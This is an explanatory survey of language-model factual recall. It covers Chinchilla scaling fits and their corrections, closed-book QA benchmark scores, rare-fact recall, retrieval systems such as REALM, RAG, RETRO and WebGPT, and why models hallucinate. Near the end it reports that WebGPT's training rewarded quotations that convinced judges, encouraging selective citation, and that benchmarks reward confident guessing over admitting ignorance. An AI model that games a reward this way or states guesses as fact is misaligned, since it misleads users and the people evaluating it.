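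Gopher and Chinchilla had nearly the same compute budget but divided it differently.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Size penalty, A/N^α | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Text penalty, B/D^β | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla loses 0.031 by being a quarter of Gopher's size and gains 0.088 from the extra text. The formula also gives the best division of a budget. If compute is fixed, doubling N halves D, and the loss is lowest at the point where a small change in either direction brings no gain. That happens when

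α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

For Gopher, the left side is 0.018 and the right side is 0.070, so it had far too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. For Chinchilla, the two sides are 0.028 and 0.046. By this formula, even Chinchilla was too large, and the best model for the budget would have had about 40 billion parameters. The other two methods gave a size nearer 70 billion, the size Hoffmann and colleagues built.

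That mismatch came from a mistake in the fit. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original constants matched the data poorly, partly because Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program averaged the errors when it should have added them up, which made it stop too early. They also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflated the text penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. The early stop also explains why they reported such narrow error margins, which would have required about 600,000 training runs.

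The corrected formula is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With the corrected constants, the formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so the predicted improvement is less than half as large as with the original constants. But the two sides of the balance condition are now almost equal for Chinchilla, at about 0.028 each. At Chinchilla's scale, the original constants imply about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used.

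Later checks have found more faults without changing that advice much. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the published parameter counts of the test models differ from the standard formula by 7.4% on average, but the best ratio stays near 20 whichever count is used. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), general-purpose curve-fitting methods match the data better than the formula does but lead to a similar split between model size and training text. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) identifies systematic biases in the method that uses fixed compute budgets. The formula has stayed in use, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a study of how hard such laws are to estimate, describes this way of fitting it as widely used.

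None of these formulas predicts how many questions a model will answer correctly, so researchers still had to test recall directly. Loss is an average over all tokens, and only a small share of tokens depend on knowing a particular fact. From Gopher to Chinchilla, the predicted loss falls by only 1% to 3%, depending on the constants, while the TriviaQA score rises by about ten points.

### The scores from GPT-2 to PaLM

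The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly by exact match, with no access to documents.

| Model | Parameters | How researchers prepared it | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | examples in the prompt | not tested | 4.1 |
| T5 | 220 million | fine-tuning | 29.1 | 25.9 |
| T5 | 11 billion | fine-tuning | 50.1 | 32.6 |
| T5, extra training on names and dates | 11 billion | fine-tuning | 60.5 | 34.8 |
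| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 64 examples in the prompt | 71.2 | 29.9 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 5 examples in the prompt | 63.6 | 24.5 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 64 examples in the prompt | 61.3 | 28.2 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5 examples in the prompt | 73.2 | 31.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 64 examples in the prompt | 72.3 | 35.5 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 1 example in the prompt | 81.4 | not shown |

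The TriviaQA scores for T5 and GPT-3 come from the official test set, and those for Gopher and Chinchilla come from what Hoffmann and colleagues call the unfiltered test set. They list GPT-3's 71.2% as directly comparable to their own results.

Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 a few sample questions with short answers so that it would reply in the same style. It answered only 4.1% of the questions in Natural Questions correctly, but that was about five times the score of their smallest model, which has 117 million parameters. The smallest model did no better than a rule that gives the most common answer for each type of question, such as "who" or "where", which scores 1.0%. One of the researchers, who had thought of himself as good at trivia, tried 100 of the questions and got 14 right, or 17 with generous marking. GPT-2 was also at a disadvantage because the answers to Natural Questions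 come from Wikipedia, and Radford and colleagues had removed every Wikipedia page from its training text.

Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of T5, and the TriviaQA score rose with size from 29.1% to 35.9%, 43.4% and 50.1%. Each model was roughly three to four times larger than the previous one and scored about seven points higher.

Further training on names and dates made a bigger difference than the last of those steps. Before fine-tuning, Roberts and colleagues trained T5 for another 100,000 training steps on Wikipedia sentences with a name or date hidden, a method called salient span masking. This raised the largest model's TriviaQA score by 10.4 points, to 60.5%. Hiding random pieces of the same sentences gave no significant gain, so the benefit came from training on names and dates and not simply from more Wikipedia. Training a model from scratch on Wikipedia alone gave much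 worse results, probably because Wikipedia is too small for a model of that size.

GPT-3 was not fine-tuned on questions, but it scored 64.3% on TriviaQA with no examples in its prompt, more than any version of T5, and 71.2% with 64 examples. OpenAI also trained smaller versions on the same 300 billion tokens, so comparing them shows the effect of size.

| Parameters | TriviaQA, 64 examples | Natural Questions, 64 examples |
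|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1 | 9.7 |
| 13 billion | 57.5 | 21.0 |
| 175 billion | 71.2 | 29.9 |

On TriviaQA, each of the first two tenfold increases in model size added about 25 points, while the last increase, of about thirteenfold, added 14. Some slowdown is inevitable as a score approaches 100%. The slowdown was less evident on Natural Questions, where the gains were 8, 11 and 9 points.

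### More text at equal compute

Gopher was larger than GPT-3 and Chinchilla but scored lower than both on TriviaQA, so size alone did not determine closed-book scores. Chinchilla, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, led it on TriviaQA by 14.2 points with no examples, 9.6 with five and 11.0 with 64. On Natural Questions, its lead was about 7 points in every setting. Hoffmann and colleagues give two figures for Gopher on Natural Questions with five examples, 24.5% in their results table and 21% in the text, but Chinchilla scored higher than both.

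This is the best evidence from the period that more text improves recall at equal compute, because the two models have nearly the same architecture and training sources. But Chinchilla also used a newer version of the program that adjusts the parameters, kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training, and split text into tokens slightly differently. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the first two changes improved results in smaller models. By the 6ND rule, Chinchilla also used about 17% more compute than Gopher, though the more detailed count that Hoffmann and colleagues prefer puts Gopher's total higher and removes most of the difference.

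More training text can add new facts or repeat the same ones, and Chinchilla's did both. Its training run covered about three-quarters of the books in the collection and went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. The published proportions imply that Gopher's covered only about a seventh of the books and went through Wikipedia about one and a half times. Gopher had ample capacity to store these facts, but a fact must appear many times in training for a model to store it reliably, and most of them appeared less often in Gopher's.

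GPT-3's TriviaQA result also fits this explanation. GPT-3 also went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times, and its TriviaQA score with 64 examples was within about a point of Chinchilla's, though it was trained on much less text overall. TriviaQA's answers are mostly the titles of Wikipedia articles, so the repeated passes may have helped. But three models that differ in many other ways are not enough to confirm this. On Natural Questions, GPT-3 scored much closer to Gopher than to Chinchilla. Roberts and colleagues also found that further ordinary training on Wikipedia barely improved T5's results, although T5's web text probably already included many of the articles.

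### Repeated questions and versions of the tests

T5's scores may partly reflect its fine-tuning on similar questions, a problem that the prompted models mostly avoid. A version with 220 million parameters scored 25.9% on Natural Questions, while a GPT-3 model 60 times larger scored 21.0% from a prompt. The small T5 is unlikely to have stored more facts, but it had been fine-tuned on about 80,000 questions from the same source as the test.

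Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, compared 1,000 test questions from each of the three commonly used datasets with the training questions. Between 27.5% and 33.6% of the test questions had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training set, and most of these pairs differed by only a word or two. For example, "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" was a test question, and "who does max voice in a goofy movie" was a training question.

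They then split the scores of the largest T5, with the extra training on names and dates, according to this overlap. On Natural Questions it got

- 77.2% when the training set contained a version of the question,
- 22.2% when it contained the answer but not the question,
- 9.4% when it contained neither.

About a third of the test questions are in the first group, so they contribute roughly 25 of the model's 36.6 points. Lewis and colleagues also built a program that finds the most similar training question and copies its answer. It scored 26.7%, slightly more than the small T5.

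The 9.4% probably understates what T5 learned in pre-training. Questions whose answers never appear in the training set tend to have less common answers, so they would be harder for any model. T5 could also have answered some of the repeated questions without having trained on them. Still, T5's scores reflect facts learned in fine-tuning as well as pre-training, and GPT-3's 64-example prompt could supply far fewer facts than fine-tuning. The true gain in recall from T5 to GPT-3 was therefore larger than the 10.7-point gap between their best TriviaQA scores in the table.

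Prompted models may also have seen the test questions during training, because their training text comes from the web. OpenAI's researchers tried to remove such overlaps before training GPT-3, but a bug left some in place. Afterwards they flagged every TriviaQA question that shared a run of ten words with the training text, 1,390 out of 7,993. GPT-3 scored 70.8% on the flagged questions and 71.3% on the rest. On Natural Questions they flagged only 52 of 3,610, too few to affect the overall score. This is good evidence that GPT-3's scores did not depend on copied quiz pages, though the search could not detect reworded questions.

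T5's reported scores also vary by a few points. OpenAI's researchers and Lewis and colleagues both give the largest T5 36.6% on Natural Questions and 44.7% on WebQuestions, whereas Roberts and colleagues' own paper gives 34.8% and 40.8%. The difference is probably due to the amount of fine-tuning data. The higher-scoring model was trained on all the available questions, and the lower-scoring one on 90% of them, with the rest held back to choose when to stop training. On TriviaQA, both 60.5% and 61.6% appear as the T5 result, because a later release, pre-trained only on unlabelled text, scored 61.6%.

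The choice of TriviaQA questions has a larger effect. With 64 examples, Chinchilla scored 64.6% on what Hoffmann and colleagues call the filtered set, which retrieval researchers mostly used, and 72.3% on the unfiltered set. T5 scored 51.0% on the development questions usually used in retrieval research and 60.5% on the official test. Comparing T5's 51.0% with Chinchilla's 73.2% gives a gain of 22 points, but the gain on similar questions was about 13.

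### Why Natural Questions stayed below 40%

Closed-book scores on Natural Questions remained under about 40% through 2022, while TriviaQA scores passed 80%. Part of the gap comes from how answers are marked. Lewis and colleagues counted an average of 13.7 accepted answers per question in TriviaQA and 1.2 in Natural Questions. TriviaQA accepts any known alias of the right person or place, while Natural Questions usually requires the exact words that one annotator marked on one page. When asked who plays Red in *Orange Is the New Black*, T5 gave Kate Mulgrew's full name, Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew, which was wrong under exact-match scoring.

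Roberts and colleagues read through 150 T5 answers that had been marked wrong and found that 38% were not clear errors. They estimated that the model would score 57.8% if they credited the right answers and left out the unanswerable questions. That is more than 20 points above its official score, a larger difference than any gain from size in their study. The problem also affects systems that copy their answers from documents, but to a lesser extent. The best result with documents that Hoffmann and colleagues list for Natural Questions was only 54.4%, so Chinchilla's 35.5% was about two-thirds of what a system could achieve by consulting Wikipedia.

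The expected form of the answer is harder to guess on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA. Putting sixty-four examples in the prompt doubled GPT-3's score on Natural Questions, from 14.6% to 29.9%, but raised its TriviaQA score by only about a tenth. The examples could hardly have taught it many new facts, so most of the improvement must have come from learning what form the answers should take.

Still, marking cannot explain the whole gap, because most of those 150 errors were real. For example, when asked what the Ghost of Christmas Present sprinkles from his torch, T5 answered confetti, but the expected answer was warmth. The questions also require finer details and give fewer clues than trivia questions do. GPT-3's steady gains with size suggest that larger models were learning these details too, from a lower starting point.

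### The tests after 2022

These question sets are of little use for measuring current models. PaLM scored 81.4% on TriviaQA, which left less than 19 points to gain, and an unknown share of those depends on faulty marking. The questions and answers have also been public for years, so a developer who trains on web text would have to search it carefully to be sure of excluding them.

Some answers in Natural Questions are also out of date. One question asks who the quarterback for the Green Bay Packers is, and the dataset's answer is Aaron Rodgers, who left the team in 2023. A model with more recent knowledge could be marked wrong for naming his successor.

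Calderon and colleagues wrote new questions for WikiProfile and did not rely on exact-match scoring, so a correct answer in different words could still count.

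## Why rare facts are missed and what looking them up adds

Closed-book scores average over famous and obscure facts, and models do much worse on the obscure ones, which appear less often in the training data. Larger models need fewer repetitions to recall a fact, but none tested by 2022 recalled rare facts reliably, so researchers also built systems that look facts up.

### Counting the documents behind a fact

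Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' accuracy on each question with the number of relevant documents in their training data. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. To find these, they ran an entity linker, a program that recognises the people, places and things named in a text, over 2.1 terabytes of text. This included the training data of two families of open models, GPT-Neo (up to 20 billion parameters) and BLOOM (up to 176 billion).

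A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying he was born there. The researchers read one counted document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. A third contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. A count of 300 therefore means roughly 100 documents that give the answer.

Accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents in every model. The largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions with around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% of those with around 10,000. Model size also affected accuracy. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model scored over four times as high as the smallest, which has 560 million parameters.

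Models might miss rare facts because questions about them are harder. Kandpal and colleagues tested this using human answers to Natural Questions, which were most accurate on questions with the fewest relevant documents. But the annotators could read the Wikipedia text, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how hard the questions are to answer from memory.

Their retraining experiment is more convincing. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a collection of web pages, then chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of document counts. They deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of the collection, and trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy fell markedly on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It changed little on questions with few, which the first model had mostly got wrong. The new model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may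 explain a small part of the drop.

Kandpal and colleagues estimated how large a model would have to be to answer rare questions well. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose almost linearly with the logarithm of their size. Extrapolating that trend to human accuracy gives a model with more than 10¹⁸ (a quintillion) parameters. The paper's introduction instead gives 10¹⁵ (a quadrillion), and the result varies between models and question sets. Even a quadrillion parameters is more than 5,000 times the size of the largest BLOOM model tested, so neither number is much use as a forecast. The data do show that accuracy on rare facts improved slowly with size over the range tested.

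Kandpal and colleagues also doubted that more text would help much, because multiplying a collection by five usually brings only small gains in accuracy. Chinchilla's lead over Gopher suggests that this was too pessimistic for TriviaQA. But TriviaQA mostly asks about facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, and the gain on rarer facts could be smaller. Choosing different sources may not help either, because the same facts tend to be common or rare in all five collections they examined, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

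### PopQA

Counting documents requires access to the training data, which developers often keep private. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) instead used the monthly page views of a subject's Wikipedia article. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, by sampling facts from Wikidata and putting them into templates such as "Who was the director of [film]?" The facts cover 16 relations, including birthplace, occupation and author, and their subjects range from famous to almost unknown. An answer counts as correct if any part of it matches an accepted answer, which is more lenient than requiring an exact match.

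A later version of GPT-3 answered about 35% of PopQA questions correctly from memory, and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model answered 25%. Nearly all the gain from size came from questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, a 6-billion-parameter model scored 15%, GPT-Neo 16% and GPT-3 19%.

Some of those correct answers were probably guesses. A person's name often suggests a nationality, and a model that always answers "red" will get some questions about colours right. For the relation "country", accuracy was high and did not depend on popularity, which suggests that the models were using clues in the names. Real recall of the rarest facts was therefore probably lower than these figures.

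Kandpal and colleagues call model size highly beneficial for recalling rare facts, while Mallen and colleagues found that it barely helped. The two studies define rarity differently, and accuracy that rises slowly with the logarithm of model size can look flat over a short range of sizes. Both studies concluded that no practical increase in size would have solved the problem. Neither separates facts that a model never stored from facts it stored but could not recall. The WikiProfile study found that newer models store many facts they fail to recall.

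### A formula for recall

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined model size and topic frequency in one formula. They asked each model for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, without access to a search engine. The topics ranged from "energy", with 8.6 million works in the public catalogue OpenAlex, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32.

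An automatic system called SourceVerify looked up each reference and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the real record, subtracting points for details that contradicted it. The researchers multiplied this score by a second one for relevance to the topic, which gave a quality between 0 and 1. Their main analysis covers 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, and 3,661 references. The best fit was

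quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

- P is the number of parameters in billions.
- S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, following an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 0.5.

Increasing the parameters tenfold adds 1.48 to the sum inside the brackets, which raises quality from 0.32 to 0.68 if the increase is centred on the middle of the curve. Increasing the literature tenfold adds only 0.46, which raises quality from 0.44 to 0.56 under the same condition. In this formula, a tenfold increase in the literature has about the same effect as doubling the parameters, because 10^(0.46/1.48) is about 2.

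The formula also predicts how many works a topic needs for a model to reach a quality of 0.5. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the number is about 220,000, slightly fewer than "environmental science" has. For one with 405 billion, it is about 780, close to the number on "mini-grid electrification".

Smith and colleagues explain the shape of the curve as a competition between signal and noise. A model stores more facts than it has independent directions in its vectors, so the facts overlap and interfere. Repetition in training strengthens the signal for a fact, and more parameters reduce the interference. They offer this explanation to motivate the formula, and note that the data fit it but don't rule out other explanations.

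Citation counts also support the idea that models learn common facts first. Papers in the correct references from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation in quality (R² = 0.599). Size alone explains 42 percentage points, and topic frequency adds 18. Models of the same size but with different training differed by up to 0.23, which neither size nor topic frequency can explain. The estimates come from comparing existing models, and newer models may differ in the quality of their training text as well as in size.

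References are a narrow sample of facts. They have a fixed format, may be unusually common in training text, and can be checked against a public catalogue. Smith and colleagues warn that the three constants may not apply to other kinds of knowledge. The models also chose which references to give, so the test mostly measures recall of the best-known papers on a topic, whereas each PopQA question tests one particular fact. The number of works on a topic is also hard to interpret, because a larger literature contains more separate facts as well as more repetition. A model asked for ten papers on rural school dropout has few real ones to choose from, which alone could lower its score.

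SourceVerify seems reliable. It matched human reviewers on 94.4% of 301 ratings and never classified an invented reference as real. One of the researchers co-founded the company behind it, but the other four carried out this check.

The largest open model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters), still had difficulty with rare topics, scoring 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues calculate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on rural school dropout, although the rounded constants above give about 33 trillion. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a review by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), also describes failures on rare, specialised and time-dependent knowledge that persist in larger models.

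### How retrieval works

Retrieval means fetching documents and placing them before the model while it answers. The systems of 2020 and 2021 differ in detail, but most follow the same steps:

1. **Index.** Before any question arrives, the developers cut a document collection into short passages and compute a vector for each one.
2. **Query.** A network turns the question into a vector of the same length.
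3. **Fetch.** The system compares the question's vector with those of the passages and takes the few closest.
4. **Condition.** It gives these passages to the language model together with the question.
5. **Answer.** The model computes its answer from both, as well as from what its parameters store.

DrQA worked in roughly this way in 2017, but it found articles by counting matching words. Vectors can match a question to a passage that expresses the same idea in different words.

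Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, trained the search and the language model together. Their index held about 13 million passages from Wikipedia. For a question x and a passage z, the relevance score f(x, z) is the inner product of their vectors, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. The system converts the scores into probabilities and averages over the passages:

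p(z | x) = exp f(x, z) / Σ exp f(x, z′)

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | z, x) × p(z | x)

Here y is the answer, the first sum runs over all passages z′, and the second runs over all passages z. In practice, the system uses only the few highest-scoring passages.

REALM learns which passages are useful without labels that mark them. Suppose it gives passage A a probability of 0.6 and passage B 0.4, and the right answer has a probability of 0.9 with A and 0.1 with B. The overall probability of the right answer is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The right answer is more likely than this with A, so training raises A's score in proportion to (0.9/0.58 − 1) × 0.6, or about 0.33. It is less likely with B, so B's score falls by the same amount.

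Guu and colleagues applied this in REALM, which they trained on Wikipedia and news sentences with a name or date hidden and then fine-tuned on questions. In one example, the missing word was "Fermat" in a sentence explaining that an equilateral triangle is easy to construct because 3 is a Fermat prime. BERT gave the word a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴. REALM retrieved passages including one about 257, another Fermat prime, and gave the word an average probability of 0.129 across them.

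RAG, which Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, combines BART with an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Unlike REALM, which selects its answer from a passage, RAG writes its answer token by token, so it can use a passage that contains only a clue. On Natural Questions, RAG correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer, while a system that can only copy from those passages would have answered none of them.

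*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes RETRO, a model that uses retrieval when predicting any text, not just when answering questions. RETRO divides a text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, it finds similar chunks in a database of up to 1.75 trillion tokens, and uses those chunks and the text that followed them in the database to predict what comes next. On ordinary web text, this improved prediction about as much as a tenfold increase in parameters. Part of the gain came from copying some test passages that also appeared in the database.

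### Scores with and without documents

The table compares exact-match scores on Natural Questions. For T5, it uses the higher of the two published sets of scores.

| System | Parameters | Looks up documents | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 11 billion | no | 34.5 |
| T5, extra training on names and dates | 11 billion | no | 36.6 |
| GPT-3, 64 examples | 175 billion | no | 29.9 |
| RETRO's closed-book counterpart | 7 billion | no | 30.4 |
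| REALM | 330 million | yes | 40.4 |
| RAG | 400 million, plus the retriever | yes | 44.5 |
| RETRO | 7.5 billion | yes | 45.5 |

REALM beat the ordinary T5 by about six points with roughly a thirtieth of the parameters. The fairest comparison is between RETRO and its counterpart without retrieval, because Borgeaud and colleagues built both and they are almost the same size. Looking up documents added 15 points. For this test, RETRO used 20 Wikipedia passages per question from a separate search system, so the gain does not depend on the trillion-token database.

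Retrieval did not always give the best score. On TriviaQA's official test, RAG scored 68.0%, well above T5's 60.5%, but GPT-3 reached 71.2% without retrieval. GPT-3 has over 400 times as many parameters as BART, RAG's generator, and TriviaQA mostly asks about well-known facts.

Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models three Wikipedia paragraphs per question, chosen by word matching, and accuracy improved at every level of rarity, most of all for the rarest facts. On the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters and one retrieved paragraph did better than GPT-3 without one. *To Memorize or to Retrieve (2026)* treats retrieval as a way to change what pre-training has to achieve, since some knowledge can stay outside the parameters.

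### Searching the web

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser instead of a fixed index. At each step, the model receives the question, part of the current page and a summary of its earlier actions. It then outputs a command, such as to search Bing, click a link or save a quotation. When it stops browsing, it writes an answer from the saved quotations and cites them.

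GPT-3 had not been trained to use these commands, so the researchers fine-tuned it on about 6,000 examples of people using the browser. They also trained a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the second model ranked highest.

WebGPT was tested mainly on open questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Judges preferred its answers 56% of the time over those written by the people who had demonstrated the browser, and 69% of the time over the top-voted Reddit answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, which was better than GPT-3 without browsing but below human performance. The comparison with GPT-3 combines the effects of searching, human examples and choosing among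 64 attempts, so it does not show how much searching alone contributed.

### When a fetched passage misleads

Retrieving the wrong passage can make a model miss a question it would otherwise answer correctly. Mallen and colleagues sorted the PopQA questions by whether GPT-3 answered them correctly with and without a retrieved paragraph.

| | Correct with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
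|---|---|---|
| **Correct from memory** | 24% | 10% |
| **Wrong from memory** | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval corrected 17% of the answers and changed another 10% from right to wrong, for a net gain of 7 points. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the cases where retrieval helped, but in only 14% of the cases where it did harm.

Retrieval did the most harm on questions about popular subjects, because GPT-3 could already answer many of them without it. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed Adaptive Retrieval, which fetches a paragraph only if the subject's page views fall below a threshold. They set the threshold separately for each relation, using a sample of questions. The best version scored 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. For popular subjects, this version had GPT-3 write its own background passage before answering, much like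 the recitation method tested on PaLM. Adaptive Retrieval could also halve the cost of using GPT-3. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained little, because they could answer too few questions without retrieval.

### Facts that change

A model's parameters reflect the world as its training text described it. Lewis, Perez and colleagues tested whether replacing the documents a model retrieves would bring it up to date. They listed 82 political offices whose holders changed between December 2016 and December 2018, then gave RAG a Wikipedia index from each date and asked it questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?"

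With the 2016 index, RAG correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders, and with the 2018 index it correctly named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the index and the leaders came from different years, it scored 4% and 12%. Changing the documents changed RAG's answers without further training. But each index was a snapshot, so RAG would have gone out of date again without a new one. WebGPT avoids this by searching the live web, provided the search finds a current page.

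Adaptive Retrieval could make the problem worse. A large country's head of government is a popular subject, so the rule might skip the search and leave the model to name someone who has left office. PopQA could hardly reveal this, because many of its relations, such as a person's birthplace or a film's director, never change. A rule for when to search would need to account for how quickly a fact changes as well as how well known it is.

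### Answers and their sources

A system can fetch the right document and still write its answer from its parameters. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021), Krishna, Roy and Iyyer found that their retrieval system's paragraph-length answers were not grounded in the documents it fetched. RAG's answers about political leaders clearly did follow its documents, but those answers were only names, and a paragraph gives a model far more room to add things from its parameters.

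WebGPT's citations make its answers easier to check. It copies each quotation from a real page, so it cannot invent sources as models often do when listing references from memory. The quoted page may still be wrong, or the answer may misstate it. Nakano and colleagues report that WebGPT's remaining factual errors were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining information. It also sometimes relied on very poor sources. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish will bring success, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

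The training method may encourage selective citation. To save time and reduce disagreement, Nakano and colleagues asked their judges whether the references supported each claim, not whether the claim was true. This rewards a model for finding quotations that convince judges, even if most of the evidence points the other way. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept whatever a question assumed, and expected the problem to worsen with more capable models. As a possible remedy, they suggested training models to look for evidence for and against a claim.

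## Why models state false answers with confidence

When a model lacks a fact and has no search tool, it usually answers anyway, in the same fluent style it uses when it is right. Researchers call such an answer a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

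### How prediction fills the gap

Training text repeats the form of a sentence far more often than any one fact. Many sentences give a date after "was born on", so the model learns that a date comes next, whoever the sentence is about. If the model has no usable link between the person's name and a date, it spreads probability over many dates. It gives very little probability to an admission of ignorance, because people who don't know a birthday seldom write "was born on". The decoding rule, which chooses tokens from these probabilities, then picks one of the dates. The reader sees "15 June" but not its probability, which may be below 1%.

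Kalai and colleagues prove that errors of this kind follow from training on prediction, even if every training sentence is true. Their proof compares writing with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the easier task if a statement counts as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that judges badly must therefore also write badly:

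error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

- The error rate is the share of the model's own statements that are false.
- The misjudgement rate is how often it misclassifies statements drawn from an even mix of valid ones and random errors.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors. It is small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
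- δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text. It is normally small after pre-training, because a model could lower its loss by correcting such a mismatch.

If true and false birthdays look alike to the model, it misjudges about half of them. The error rate is then close to 100%.

For facts that follow no pattern, the theory also gives a rough minimum error rate. Suppose 1,000 training sentences state a birthday, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. About 20% of further birthday sentences would therefore concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. A base model that imitates the text will write such sentences at about the same rate and get nearly all of them wrong. Kalai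 and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had reached a similar bound for a simpler case, without prompts or the option of answering "I don't know".

Real models do worse than this minimum. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model needs hundreds of repetitions to store facts efficiently, so it can also miss facts that appear dozens of times. But the proof applies only to models that match the distribution of their training text. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered from a fixed list and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Further training could in principle move a language model towards that behaviour.

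### Tests that reward guessing

Developers judge that further training largely by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. The closed-book tests of 2019 to 2022 worked this way too. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing an answer correctly. Its average score is

- 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 if errors cost nothing,
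- 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 if each error costs 3 points.

Abstaining scores 0 under both rules. Under the first, even a 1% chance makes a guess worthwhile. Under the second, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes guessing pay only when confidence is above t. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their own formula gives 3.)

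Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, though its marking guide may still rank an honest "I don't know" below an answer with invented details. They want the main benchmarks to state a confidence threshold in each question and penalise errors to match. They expect little from separate hallucination tests, because a model that always guesses would still score higher on the benchmarks that developers compete over.

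The arithmetic shows which strategy earns the most points, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from training towards those points. It also cannot explain the false answers of a base model such as GPT-3, whose training involved no benchmark scores. The explanation for base models has to come from the statistical argument.

### TruthfulQA

Models give some false answers because they learned them from their training text. Many people write that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, for example, so a model that predicts human text better might repeat the claim more often. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call such answers imitative falsehoods and built a test to provoke them. Other false answers come from a failure to learn, and a better model should give fewer of these. GPT-3, for instance, gives 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123 (the correct answer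 is 152,643) because it has failed to learn multiplication.

Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They tried these on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped the ones it consistently got right, which left 437. With that experience, they wrote another 380 without trying them on the model. The 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues themselves judged the written answers. An answer counted as true if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. They scored separately whether each answer was informative.

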